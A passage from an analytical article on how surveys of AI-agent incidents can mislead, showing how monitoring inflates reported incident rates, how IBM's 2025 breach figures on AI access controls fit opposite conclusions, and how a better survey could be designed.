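None of these figures compares incident rates at companies that have a particular safeguard with rates at companies without it. That comparison would be the most useful one a survey could offer, but a simple version could easily give the wrong answer. Suppose 60% of companies have an incident each year, whether or not they monitor their agents, and that companies with monitoring notice 90% of their incidents while the others notice 30%. In a survey, 54% of the companies with monitoring and 18% of the others would report an incident. Monitoring would appear to triple the risk, although it only made companies more likely to notice incidents.

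The opposite error is also common. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which covers AI systems in general rather than agents, found that 13% of organisations had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI. This is strong evidence for access controls only if a much smaller share of the other organisations lacked them. The table assumes that none of the others had a breach.

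| Share of unbreached organisations without access controls | Breach rate without controls | Breach rate with controls |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 97% | 13% | 13% |
| 80% | 15% | 2% |
| 50% | 22% | 1% |

In the top row, access controls make no difference, while in the bottom row, organisations without them are about 25 times as likely to suffer a breach. The 97% figure is compatible with both. Even if IBM had surveyed every organisation, those with access controls may have larger security teams and better-trained staff, which could explain part of the gap.

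A better survey would ask about events that companies notice regardless of their monitoring, such as a payment their bank had to recall or a database they had to restore. It would also ask how many sessions each company's agents ran and when the company introduced each safeguard. Researchers could then measure how a company's incident rate changed after it introduced a safeguard, and compare that with the change at companies that introduced none. A company that introduces a safeguard gradually could make a similar comparison between its own teams by choosing at random which ones get it first.
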